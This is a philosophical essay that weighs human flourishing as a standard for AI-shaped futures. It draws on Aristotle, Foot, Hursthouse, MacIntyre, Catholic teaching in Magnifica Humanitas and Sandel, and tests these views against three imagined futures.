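# Human flourishing as a standard for judging a future shaped by advanced AI

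## What flourishing means and how a future can be judged by it

To flourish is to live well over a whole life, as the kind of being one is. The idea came into Western philosophy through the Greek word *eudaimonia*, and it now serves as a standard in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). People who use this standard hold that faster growth, longer lives and more capable machines are worth having to the extent that people live well with them, and that a future could have all of these and still go badly.

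Hardly anyone objects to the standard in that form, but people disagree about what flourishing is. Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that most people call the highest good *eudaimonia* and take it to mean living well and acting well, but disagree about what it consists of. Even the same person, he noted, calls it health when ill and wealth when poor. Advanced AI widens the disagreement because it could bring about lives without necessary work, perhaps lives without ageing, and perhaps whole societies without human beings. Earlier philosophers had little occasion to consider these possibilities.

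### What eudaimonia means

The Greek word *eudaimon* combines *eu*, "well", with *daimon*, a god or spirit, so by origin it describes someone whom a god favours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, Aristotle did not draw on this origin and used the word simply to mean "living well". Calling someone *eudaimon* evaluates their life rather than just describing their mood.

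No English word exactly translates *eudaimonia*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes problems with the two usual translations, "happiness" and "flourishing". "Happiness" suggests something each person is the final judge of, since someone who thinks she is happy generally is. "Flourishing" is closer, because people can be wrong about whether they are flourishing, just as they can be wrong about whether they are healthy. But "flourishing" also applies to plants, while only rational beings can be *eudaimon*.

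Well-being, the more common term in recent philosophy, is how good a life is for the one who lives it. Many philosophers treat it as another word for flourishing, but the two can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) allows that people who give up some of their own good for others may live excellent lives that are not the best lives for them. Some writers on the long-term future use "flourishing" more broadly still, to mean how valuable the future is if humanity survives.

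People confuse flourishing with pleasure more often than with anything else. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle argued against this view using the example of the ox that Egyptians worshipped as the god Apis. The ox had more food and sex than many kings, but Aristotle thought only a slavish person would choose life for those pleasures alone. He still thought the good life was enjoyable, and in the same book he called happiness the most pleasant thing there is.

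Satisfaction with one's life is different again, because it depends on the standards a person judges it by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life after the diagnosis than before it. He has come to care more about gratitude and fortitude, but he could consistently believe that he was better off when he was well. People throughout a country might also report high satisfaction only because they expect very little.

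In everyday speech, "well-being" often just means health. Health is plausibly one part of a good life, but a healthy person can be lonely or bored for decades.

Moral goodness is harder to separate from flourishing, since philosophers in Aristotle's tradition make virtue a part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* still distinguishes the two, noting that a gift to charity can be morally good while it remains an open question whether giving it was good for the giver. Aristotle himself thought a good character was not enough for flourishing. Someone could have one and sleep through life, or meet with the worst misfortunes, and he thought nobody would call that person happy except to defend a thesis. He argued from what is characteristic of human beings that flourishing consists in virtuous activity, and he thought it also requires friends, some resources and some luck.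 Plato and the Stoics (a later Greek and Roman school) held that virtue is enough.

### The main theories

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three kinds, a division that the British philosopher Derek Parfit set out in 1984.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, measured pleasures by their intensity and duration. John Stuart Mill later added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could count for more than any amount of animal pleasure.

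Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. What she wants has to actually happen, but she need not feel satisfied by it. They disagree about which desires count: those she has at the moment, those about her life as a whole, or only those she would still have if she were fully informed.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a person's life better even if she neither wants nor enjoys them. Some adopt a hybrid view instead, in which these goods benefit a person only if she also wants or enjoys them.

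Perfectionists hold that the good life develops one's nature or highest capacities. Many use this to explain why things belong on an objective list of goods. Knowledge, for example, is on the list because the capacity to know is part of human nature. Other perfectionists drop the appeal to human nature and speak of the best things in life, such as great art or deep friendship.

A complete theory therefore has to list what makes a life good and explain why those things do so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. Someone who thinks that only pleasure makes a life good, and that it does so because it fulfils human nature, combines the hedonist's list with the perfectionist's explanation. The choice of explanation may have few practical effects for people as they now are, but it matters a good deal for beings with a different nature. If knowledge is good because it perfects human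 nature, we can't assume that it is good for those beings, whereas if it is good in itself, the nature of the knower may make no difference.

### Parts of a good life and conditions for it

Much of the disagreement about AI and the good life is about which things are constitutive parts of that life and which are enabling conditions for it. A constitutive part is an element of the good life itself, while an enabling condition only helps to bring that life about and could be replaced by something else that does the same job.

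In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle gives a walk after dinner as an example of something that helps keep a person fit but is not part of fitness, as a strong heart is. If a pill kept a woman's heart just as strong, she could give up the walk without any loss to her health. But if she always takes the walk with an old friend, it is also part of their friendship, and the pill does not replace that. What she would lose by staying at home depends on which good is in question and whether the walk is part of it or only a means to it.

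Some conditions, such as breathing (Aristotle's example), are so general that nothing good or bad could happen to a person without them. So something can be indispensable, at least for creatures like us, without being part of what makes life good. Aristotle traced disputes about happiness to some people mistaking its necessary conditions for parts of it. People can also make the opposite mistake and treat part of a good life as only a means to it. They now disagree about whether childhood, work, ageing and death are parts of a good human life, or have only been a means to, or a burden that came with, something that technology might one day supply differently.

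### What a standard for futures has to settle

To judge a whole future by flourishing, we have to decide whose flourishing counts, what flourishing consists of, who judges, and whether the aim is a minimum for everyone or the greatest total. A theory of well-being by itself covers only what flourishing consists of.

Aristotle limited flourishing, or happiness, to human beings and perhaps gods. He thought a horse or a fish might live better or worse but could not be happy. The most common view today is invariabilism, which holds that a single account of well-being fits every being whose life can go well or badly. Such an account would cover animals and perhaps AI systems. Variabilists reply that the right account may differ between adults and children, for example, or between humans and other species. Some perfectionists also think that great achievements in art and science have value beyond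 their benefit to human lives. If they are right, a future could contain much of value even if nobody in it flourished.

Because people can be wrong about their own flourishing, an outsider may sometimes judge it better than they do. Critics call objective list theories élitist for allowing this. But a person can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still think that nobody may interfere with how others live. I expect judging and interfering to be harder to separate where AI systems make decisions on people's behalf, because such systems have to act on somebody's view of what is good for people.

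Even perfectionists disagree widely about what to aim for. Thomas Hurka, a Canadian philosopher, takes the goal to be the greatest development of all human beings at all times. On a more modest view, each person need only reach some threshold of friendship, knowledge and similar goods. Friedrich Nietzsche, on a familiar reading, gave weight only to the excellence of a few great individuals such as Goethe. Suppose one future gives ten billion people decent lives, worth 5 each on some scale, for a total of 50 billion. Another gives nine billion people magnificent lives worth 9 each and leaves one billion in misery at −5, for a total of 76 billion. Someone who wants the greatest total prefers the second future, but someone who insists on a decent minimum for everyone rejects it. Both assume that lives can be scored this way, which a believer in several incomparable goods would deny.

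### General AI

A general AI is an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. Researchers usually call this "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, and define it in different ways. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes testing for it with the kinds of cognitive tests people take. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-level scale of generality, on which a system at the fourth level has mastered most domains of human cognitive work and a system at the fifth has mastered all of them.

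Both approaches measure AI against human beings. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ so much in ability, education and access to tools. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that definitions of AGI contain value judgements even when they look purely technical. These are fair objections to any attempt to date the arrival of AGI, but they matter less in a discussion of distant futures, where the AI would be past any likely threshold.

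The definition concerns only ability, so a system could meet it without being conscious, having a body or ever having been a child. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that many people now use "AGI" to mean a superhuman intelligence or a conscious one.

By December 2026 some industry leaders believed that general AI already existed. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said so in September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Within days of Huang's statement, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem,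 one of the most famous in mathematics. According to the company, a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. Some researchers disagree with Huang, including Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading. There is no generally accepted test that could settle the disagreement.

### Three test futures

Three imagined futures give the accounts of flourishing something definite to disagree about. They are illustrations, not forecasts.

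In the supported future, people live and die much as they do now. A woman there grows up with her parents and a brother, goes to school, marries, has two children and dies at eighty-eight after some years of failing health. General AIs do all the necessary work. They grow the food, run the hospitals and maintain the power grid, and they make most decisions, from the national budget to her medical treatment. She never has a job that anyone needs her to do. She spends her time gardening, singing in a choir and seeing her grandchildren. When she asks for the reasons behind a decision, she gets them, and she can rarely find fault with them.

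In the ageless future, machines gestate every child. Human parents raise the child with an AI that is there from the first week, teaches the child to read and sits with the child at night. As young adults, people take enhancements that steady their moods, speed up their reasoning and let them remember almost everything. After that they do not age. A man of four hundred has the body of a thirty-year-old, has worked in six professions and is learning a seventh. He is not strictly immortal, since a fire or a fall could still kill him. People have few children because deaths are so rare.

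In the successor future, no human beings remain. They died out peacefully over several centuries as people had fewer and fewer children, and the last of them died in old age. General AIs carry on science, art and society. They prove theorems, send probes to other stars, compose music for one another and argue over how to share out energy. Some specialise in the history of humans, who built the first AIs. A new AI starts out as a variant of existing ones, with its abilities already in place. None of them has had a mother or a childhood, and none need grow old or die. Whether any of them is conscious is an open question.

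## The view that to flourish is to live a human form of life well

Aristotle gave the oldest developed account of flourishing, which holds that people flourish by living a characteristically human life well. Since the 1950s, Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and others have rebuilt this account without his biology, and philosophers usually call the result neo-Aristotelian naturalism. Because it ties what is good for people to the kind of being they are, its supporters have reason to worry about both machines that take over human activities and technology that changes human beings.

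### Aristotle's function argument

In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wants to say more about happiness than that it is the highest good. Starting from the examples of flute-players and sculptors, he argues that when a thing has a function (*ergon*, its characteristic work), its good lies in doing that work well.

His next premise is that human beings as such have a function. He supports it mostly by asking whether carpenters and shoemakers could have a function and a human being none, and whether the whole person must not have one, since the eye, the hand and the foot each do. This is the weakest step. A carpenter has a function because people want tables, and an eye has one because it serves the body, but human beings are not obviously for anything. The premise is more plausible if "function" just means the activity characteristic of a kind of thing, which is how modern Aristotelians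 generally read it.

Aristotle finds the human function by elimination. He rules out nutrition and growth because plants share them, and perception because horses and oxen share it. This leaves a life of action involving *logos*, a word that covers both reason and speech. He adds that the function is using reason, not merely having it.

Aristotle's elimination assumes that our good lies in what only we have, which is doubtful. Only human beings run prisons, and nobody thinks the human good consists in running them. General AI adds another difficulty, because it too would reason and use language, at least by any outward test. Aristotle would then have to rule out reason, just as he ruled out perception. Modern Aristotelians can avoid this by asking what is characteristic of human life as a whole, whether or not anything else shares it. Human beings reason as animals that grow up slowly and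 live together, and they would still do so if machines reasoned too.

The remaining premises are less controversial. An excellent lyre-player does the same thing as any other lyre-player, but does it well. To do something well is to do it with the virtue (*aretē*, excellence) that belongs to it. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue. Aristotle uses "soul" to mean whatever makes a living thing alive.

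Aristotle then adds "in a complete life", because one good day does not make a person happy, just as one swallow does not make a spring. Later in the same book he says that children cannot be happy yet, and that we call them happy only because of our hopes for them. He also mentions Priam, the king of Troy, who prospered for most of his life and lost nearly everything in old age. A complete life therefore seems to need enough time to develop a good character and use it, without ruin at the end. Aristotle also calls the happy life self-sufficient, meaning that it is desirable on its own and lacks nothing. None of these conditions requires a complete life to end by ninety.

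### From wolves to people

The modern version begins with sentences such as "the wolf hunts in packs", which the American philosopher Michael Thompson compares to the voice-over of a nature documentary. Such sentences describe a life form, the characteristic way in which members of a species live, develop, reproduce and die. They can be true even if most members of the species don't fit them. A lone wolf does not refute the sentence about packs, and Thompson points out that the mayfly breeds shortly before dying, although most mayflies die long before they breed.

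Thompson thinks we need such statements even to see something as alive. Cell division is reproduction in an amoeba but growth or repair in a human body, and a closer look through the microscope would not reveal the difference. In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson (2007) argues against an exaggerated empiricism about how we know our own life form. People know something of human life by living it, not only by watching other people as a naturalist watches wolves.

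A description of a life form also provides a standard. If the wolf hunts in packs, a wolf that does not is defective in that respect. The British philosopher Philippa Foot, who had taught Thompson, built her book *Natural Goodness* (2001) on this idea. For Foot, a departure from the description is a defect only if it affects a feature that plays a part in the life of the species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) gives her example of a blue tit without the blue patch on its head, which has nothing wrong with it because it can carry on its life unhindered. Levy (2009) adds that a slow deer is defective even on a day when the swift deer runs into a trap, and that a honeybee that does not dance is defective even if it never suffers for it.

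Foot uses the example of a wolf to extend her account from animals to people. Wolves that hunt together can bring down elk that one wolf could rarely kill. Suppose one wolf hangs back during the hunt and then eats from the carcass. It is well fed and better rested than the others, but it is defective as a wolf.

Human beings make promises, which let them rely on one another when nobody can watch or compel them. A dying mother gives a friend her savings, and he promises to bring up her son. After the funeral he keeps the money and sends the boy away. He may live comfortably, but on Foot's account he is defective as a human being in the same sense that the wolf is defective as a wolf. Unlike the wolf, he acts on what he sees as good, and he could have seen better. His defect lies in his will, so we can blame him for it.

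This gives a standard for a good human being, but it doesn't show that the friend's life goes badly for him. Aristotelians need a further link between being good and flourishing.

### Hursthouse's four ends

The New Zealand philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse tries to supply that link in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). According to Settegast's *Good Reasons and Natural Ends*, she holds that the virtues are the most reliable way to flourish, though they don't guarantee it. Honesty is likely to help, for example, because lies destroy the trust that real friendship requires.

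She builds her framework up from simpler living things. We judge a plant's parts and processes by how well they serve two ends, its own survival and the continuation of its species. Animals that can feel have a third end, their characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain. Social animals have a fourth, the good functioning of the group. These ends limit one another, so a trait that helped an individual survive by destroying its group would not count as good.

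Hursthouse holds that reason changes how people pursue their four ends, and she does not add a fifth, such as contemplation or preparing the soul for an afterlife. Wolves rear their young in much the same way everywhere, but people do it in countless ways and can criticise and change each of them. She concludes that the characteristic human way of living is any way that we can rightly see as good.

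This makes her view much less conservative than the phrase "human nature" suggests. Gestating children in machines would not be wrong just because it was new. An opponent would have to show that it harmed one of the four ends, perhaps because the children suffered or because parents cared less about them. Whether it did so is partly a matter of evidence.

### Dependence and care

Aristotle's ideal man is a healthy adult who is ashamed to accept favours. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre set out to correct this picture in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). He had earlier hoped to do ethics in Aristotle's tradition without biology, but now thought this was a mistake. Human beings are animals that begin life helpless, are often ill or injured, and usually become dependent again if they live long enough. Some are severely disabled all their lives. MacIntyre complained that moral philosophers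 had mostly written about such people as a group separate from themselves.

MacIntyre's argument depends on how people acquire practical reason, the capacity at the centre of Aristotle's account. A small child acts on whatever she wants. To become what he calls an independent practical reasoner, she has to learn to stand back from her desires, imagine different futures and see herself honestly. She learns this from parents and teachers who care for her whether or not she turns out well. Even as an adult she needs friends who will tell her when she is wrong.

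People therefore owe others care that they cannot return in kind, and often cannot return to the same person. A man whose mother nursed him through childhood may end up nursing an uncle who did little for him. MacIntyre calls such relations networks of giving and receiving. They survive only if people give without tracking what they get back, which takes a virtue he calls just generosity. Receiving also takes virtues, such as gratitude, courtesy towards someone who gives gracelessly, and patience with someone who gives too little. A man who thinks himself self-sufficient is mistaken, and he will lack these virtues.

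It is less clear whether dependence is part of flourishing itself or only a condition that makes flourishing possible. A child's dependence on her parents helps her develop practical reason, but in that role it seems to be only an enabling condition, which another kind of upbringing might replace. Caring for someone is more plausibly part of a good life in itself. That may still not be a reason to preserve the need for care, just as admiring courage in battle is not a reason to keep wars going. MacIntyre gives good reasons to think that vulnerable people live worse when they deny their vulnerability, but he does not show that being less vulnerable would be bad, although recent papal teaching holds that people flourish through their limits.

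### Aristotle applied to AI

In the Oxford white paper *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) apply this tradition to AI. They describe human beings as rational, social and communicative animals who flourish by exercising those capacities together, and they argue that AI systems should be "intelligent tools" that help people do this. At work, AI should mainly extend valuable human abilities instead of replacing people wholesale. In politics, it could help large populations deliberate together. They also propose a qualified right to a human decision. AI would not be allowed to make some decisions, and people could opt out of others or appeal to a human.

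The proposal rests on a view of practical wisdom. Even the people who write the best rules cannot foresee every case, and goods such as friendship and knowledge cannot be measured on a common scale, so people need judgement and often have several acceptable options. Individuals and communities form their own characters by choosing among these options. A system that always chose for them would take away that opportunity, even if every option it picked was acceptable.

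They argue against building general AI at all. If people did build machines with human-level reason, they say, using them as tools would be immoral. Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some human beings were by nature only intelligent instruments, and in their view we would be repeating his error. The analogy is weaker for a system that can do intellectual work but has no experiences or interests, since slaves plainly had both. Still, the warning raises a problem for their own programme, because the more capable an intelligent tool becomes, the less sure we can be that it is only a tool.

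Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she recalls asking Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She thinks the word hides what people care about in themselves as humans and encourages them to undervalue their own agency.

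Vallor also states flatly that AI systems have no inner life, which no one can currently establish. Her objection to the word "superhuman" doesn't depend on that claim. A car is faster than any sprinter, but nobody calls it a superhuman athlete. Likewise, an AI system can outdo every mathematician at mathematics without living a human life better than anyone. This doesn't settle how much people should defer to a system that makes better decisions than they do.

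### Whether species have natures

Since Darwin, most biologists have given up the idea that all members of a species share a fixed essence. The American philosopher of biology David Hull argued in the 1980s that a species is more like a family line than a chemical element. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from, but a creature belongs to our species because of its descent, and the traits of that line vary between members and change over time. Hull was therefore suspicious of attempts to base anything as important as ethics on human nature.

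Defenders reply that a life form is not an essence of that kind, because a statement like "The wolf hunts in packs" allows exceptions and could stop being true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also argue that biologists rely on such statements, because nobody can recognize living things as living without them.

Lewens (2020), in *Species Natures*, agrees that we presuppose life forms when we describe the living world but denies that they are real. He suggests that we may be projecting them, and draws on psychological work on "folk essentialism", the tendency to credit each species with a hidden inner nature, which could explain why life forms seem so obvious. He also objects that claims about life forms are underdetermined, because it is unclear what makes one claim true and a competing one false.

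Underdetermination is the most serious of these problems for judging distant futures. In the ageless future, nobody has carried a child in the womb for centuries. It might still be true that human beings carry their young, in which case everyone there departs from the human form. Or the human form might have changed, or those people might have a new form of their own. Even if the defenders are right that we need some statements about life forms, we can't use their argument to choose among these three descriptions.

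### Whether what is natural is good

Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, and a documentary could describe this as neutrally as it describes wolves hunting in packs. Human beings have a long record of violence too. The philosopher Scott Woodcock argues that either some morally objectionable things count as good by Foot's natural norms, or she is relying on a standard from somewhere else. Jordan accepts that Foot's standard does not come from what is empirically typical but denies that this is a fatal weakness. Hacker-Wright complains that many readers still think Foot bases ethics on an empirical study of human nature, although she says that the human good is *sui generis*, a kind of its own. Foot thought, for example, that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have them need not be defective.

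The reply saves Foot from endorsing violence, but it also limits how her theory can be used. Kirkham (2013) observes that many people share the intuition that nature, or human nature, sets limits to the ends we should pursue, and that they appeal to it when new technologies appear. Foot gives them little help if their only objection to artificial wombs or longer lives is that these are unnatural. "Human beings age" is true in the same way as "the wolf hunts in packs". But unless ageing plays a part in a good human life, a person who did not age would be no more defective than a blue tit without its patch.

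A deeper worry, raised by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, is that evolution put human beings together piecemeal, so we should not expect their needs and capacities ever to fit into one harmonious life. According to Settegast, Hursthouse answers that anyone who thinks about how to live already assumes that harmony is possible, since otherwise there would be no point in trying. That seems too quick, because people can sensibly look for the best compromise between conflicting goods. And if Williams is right, someone could argue for enhancement, because a badly assembled nature gives people a reason to improve it.

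### The rational wolf

In "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), the philosopher John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It used to hunt with the pack without thinking, but now it can step back from the impulse and consider staying behind while the others hunt, then eating its share. If told that wolves need to hunt together, the wolf can agree and still ask why that gives it a reason to join the hunt today. Likewise, once human beings can reason, facts about what their species needs no longer settle what they should do.

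McDowell does not conclude that the wolf should stay behind. He thinks people come to see the reasons for acting well through a good upbringing, which gives them a "second nature", and that they can examine those reasons only from within the outlook they have acquired. Hursthouse agrees, and compares this to sailors repairing their ship at sea, replacing one plank at a time while standing on the others. As Settegast reads her, the four ends are part of what makes a reason a good one for human beings, rather than motives she offers to a sceptic, and people rely on them even when they never think about them.

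Foot similarly argues that what counts as good reasoning depends on the species. She discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who let the Nazis execute him rather than join the SS. A theory that bases all reasons on a person's desires or interests has trouble justifying the judgement that his choice was rational. Foot concludes that the theory is wrong, and that we should fit our account of rationality to such judgements instead.

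These replies are fairly convincing for people who have to live as human beings whatever they decide, but less so for people who could change what they are. Someone deciding whether to take a drug that removes the need for company cannot settle the matter by noting that human beings need company, because the drug would remove that need. She can still reason from her present outlook, in which friendship matters, and conclude that she should refuse. But someone who had already taken the drug might reason just as well from her own outlook.

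### The three test futures

In the supported future, the woman's life has most of what flourishing requires on this view. She grows up in a family, raises children and grows old among people she loves, and her society appears to meet all four of Hursthouse's ends. But Aristotle located the good in activity, and AIs now do much of what people once did. She uses her judgement at home and in the choir but never on her community's decisions. Ober and Tasioulas take from Aristotle the idea that citizens rule and are ruled in turn, and she is only ever ruled, even if she always hears good reasons. If AIs also do most of the nursing, she has fewer occasions to practise the virtues MacIntyre describes. So her life is decent but lacks a constitutive part of flourishing. If the AIs have interests of their own, the white paper's warning about slavery also applies to her society.

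Philosophers in this tradition disagree about the ageless future. Ober and Tasioulas oppose using technology to transcend human nature, partly because being human is essential to who each of us is, and partly because nobody can foresee what such a life would be like ethically. Their examples are cyborgs, uploaded minds and life in virtual reality, so their argument is weaker against a four-hundred-year-old man who still has a human body and lives among other people. A follower of Hursthouse would ask whether children raised partly by an AI learn to trust and care for people, and how a society with so few children functions. MacIntyre's readers would worry that adults who almost never need nursing might forget that they can be hurt. The view therefore gives reasons to be cautious about this future, but not to reject it outright. If these people have a new form of life, human standards may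 no longer be the right ones for them.

Nobody in the successor future flourishes in the human sense. *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* quotes Foot as confining natural goodness to living things and their parts, characteristics and operations. Unless an AI could have a life form of its own, the successors are neither good nor defective in her sense, whatever the quality of their music. The view also gives little reason to object to the way human beings disappeared. By Foot's standard, the people who chose not to have children did not necessarily choose badly. Hursthouse includes the continuance of the species among her four ends, but she uses those ends to assess how individuals live. An Aristotelian needs a further premise to conclude that humanity should have continued, namely that it is good for human beings to exist.

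## The Catholic view that people flourish through their limits

MacIntyre wanted people to acknowledge their dependence on one another, but he did not show that a less dependent life would be worse. Pope Leo XIV goes further in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching). He argues that human beings often flourish through their limitations rather than despite them, and that nothing must ever replace or surpass humanity. Leo dated the encyclical 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of the letter on industrial labour with which Leo XIII began modern Catholic social teaching.

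Leo credits technology with greatly improving living conditions. He opens with two building projects from the Bible. The builders of Babel have one language and one technology, and they want a tower that reaches heaven and makes them famous. Nehemiah rebuilds the ruined walls of Jerusalem by giving each family a section to repair and listening to their concerns. Leo wants people to approach AI as Nehemiah approached the walls, with God at the centre and everyone taking part.

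### Integral human development

In paragraphs 82 to 85, Leo makes integral human development the test of technology. Pope Paul VI established this phrase in Catholic teaching in 1967 to mean the development of every person and of the whole person. A technology can therefore fail this test by enriching some people while others fall behind, or by making everyone richer while their friendships, judgement or spiritual lives decline.

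Like Aristotle's, the Catholic standard of flourishing covers much more than income or pleasure, but it also includes an end beyond earthly life. In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, observes that nobody can call a change progress without some ideal to measure it against. The commission's own ideal is full communion with God and among human beings.

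### What AI lacks

Paragraph 99 concerns what AI lacks. Two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, had already discussed this in *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), which begins with the word "intelligence". AI researchers usually call a system intelligent because of what it can do. In the Turing test, for example, a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person and grows with the body, through sensations, emotions and relationships, whereas an AI system learns from datasets that include records of such experiences. It says that people can learn a great deal from an illness, a reconciliation or even a sunset, and that no device working only with data can match this.

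The dicasteries conclude that AI can simulate empathy but cannot feel it, and that a machine, unlike a human being, is not a moral agent. They therefore want people, never AI, to make decisions about a patient's treatment. They also warn that anyone who equates human and artificial intelligence may start to value people for the work they can do. In their view, an unconscious patient has the same dignity as anyone else, despite being able to do far less than a chatbot.

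Recent progress in AI does not refute this argument, because the dicasteries already accepted that machines could often match or surpass people at producing things like text and images. A robot that spent years learning through its own body, among people, would be harder for the argument to account for. The dicasteries write that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open whether it could later, but they deny outright that any AI application can feel empathy. Their account of how human minds develop does not show that AI can't feel empathy, since another kind of mind might develop differently.

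### Limits and grace

Leo criticises transhumanism and posthumanism in paragraphs 115 to 117. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, especially ageing and death. Posthumanists, as the International Theological Commission uses the word, doubt that there is a human form worth preserving and treat the boundary between people and machines as fluid. The commission suspects that such movements start from resentment of the human condition. If people are acceptable only once technology has improved them, those who stay as they are may come to seem superfluous. The commission also fears a division between an enhanced class, perhaps equipped for immortality, and everyone else.

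Leo makes his positive case in paragraphs 118 to 122. As a commentator in the National Catholic Reporter explains it, people are finite and dependent, so they need one another and, with luck, come to care for one another. At the encyclical's launch, the British theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) said that limits are part of how people learn compassion and generosity and gain a wisdom that is more than knowledge. For example, a man who has never been ill may be impatient with a sick colleague, but become kinder after his own month in hospital.

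In paragraph 126 Leo insists that humanity must never give way to a replacement or a superior. But in paragraphs 127 to 129 he presents grace, God's free gift of a share in his own life, as the true "more than human". Christians therefore share the transhumanist hope for a life beyond present limits, but they expect to receive it from God rather than build it themselves, as transhumanists hope to do.

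### What "through their limits" could mean

Leo might mean that limits are good only because they give people occasions to become compassionate and wise. Or he might mean that limits are themselves part of flourishing, so that a life without them would lack something good even if the person living it were just as compassionate and wise.

Leo XIV seems to treat limits as a means to flourishing. He says that people "often" flourish through their limitations, but if limits were part of the good life itself, they would always contribute to it. Rowlands also explains limits as a means of learning something else. Some of Leo's language does suggest that limits are good in themselves, as when he asks for "the acceptance of human limitations as a natural and positive reality".

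The Christian belief in resurrection is stronger evidence that Leo cannot regard every limit as good in itself. Christians hope for a risen life in which nobody falls ill, ages or dies, and the commission writes that grace overcomes "limitation, finitude and transience". If mortality were part of flourishing, the saints in heaven would lack something that people on earth have, which Catholics do not believe.

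On the reading that best fits the texts, dependence on God and on other people is good in itself, because love between created beings partly consists in giving and receiving. Illness, pain and decline are bad, but people can respond to them with love and learn from doing so.

This reading also fits the Church's approval of medicine. *Antiqua et Nova* expresses joy that technology has "remedied countless evils which used to harm and limit human beings", and the commission says that people must not resign themselves to all of life's limitations. Suppose a woman becomes more patient while nursing her husband through cancer. If a drug could have cured him in a week, nobody should have withheld it for the sake of her patience. The couple would still have needed each other in many other ways.

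### What depends on Christian faith

Grace and the resurrection are matters of faith. So are the commission's beliefs that an immortal soul makes the body a living whole and that God willed each person before birth. The dicasteries likewise base human dignity on creation in God's image. The argument depends heavily on these beliefs. For example, a person can accept death far more easily if she expects to rise again than if she expects to lose everything.

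Other parts of the argument rest on ordinary experience. An atheist can accept that people often learn compassion through need, that enhancement could widen inequality, and that present AI systems did not grow up among people. She can also agree that a person's worth does not depend on performance, though she has to explain this without appealing to God. These points give her good reasons to be careful about changing human beings, but they don't rule out ever letting something surpass humanity, since a wiser and kinder successor might avoid all the harms she fears.

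### Sandel on life as a gift

The American political philosopher Michael Sandel makes the closest secular argument in *The Case against Perfection* (2007). He starts from the fact that people do not earn the talents they are born with. If they remember this, they have reason to be humble about their success and to share its rewards with people who were less lucky.

Sandel thinks enhancement would weaken this sense of life as a gift. Parents who could choose their child's talents would be responsible for the choice, and might find it harder to love the child they had. Sandel calls the attitude they would lose "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William May. Successful people who had enhanced themselves might also believe they deserved everything they had. Sandel compares this with insurance, in which healthy people share costs with the sick partly because nobody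 knows who will fall ill. If everyone knew their genetic prospects, those with good prospects would have little reason to stay in the scheme.

Sandel argues that none of this requires a belief in God, since people call a musician gifted without deciding who gave the gift. He accepts medicine because it restores normal functioning. He also defends some embryo research that the Church condemns, so talk of gifts does not by itself lead to Catholic conclusions.

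Nick Bostrom, a philosopher sympathetic to transhumanism, objects that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria, dementia and ageing, and that people are wise to refuse them. Sandel can agree about the diseases, but ageing is harder for him. It is part of normal human functioning, so he needs a reason to respect what is normal when it harms people. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that someone can want the good that an enhancement brings without wanting mastery over nature. Sandel's warning is persuasive for parents tempted to design a child, but much less so as a reason for an adult to refuse thirty more years of health.

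### Whether "remain human" is too small an answer

Leo writes that people's duty in the age of AI is "to remain profoundly human". In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, an essay for the National Catholic Reporter, the theologian and Catholic sister Ilia Delio (2026) calls this answer too small. She argues that the word "remain" treats human nature as something finished that people only have to guard.

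Delio prefers the word "become", and draws on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who believed that evolution moves towards greater consciousness and ultimately towards Christ. He called the emerging sphere of collective mind the "noosphere". Delio thinks technology could help humanity grow in this direction if people aim for greater love and not just greater complexity. She does not side with the transhumanists, who in her view want to escape the individual body, and she agrees with Leo that people love through their limits.

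In *Does 'Humanness' Evolve?*, Seán O'Conaill replies that Leo is asking for constant conversion, not telling people to stand still. This seems the fairer reading of "remain". The commission describes identity as both a gift and a task, and says that nobody starts out fully defined. Leo's own account of grace is about people growing beyond what they are now.

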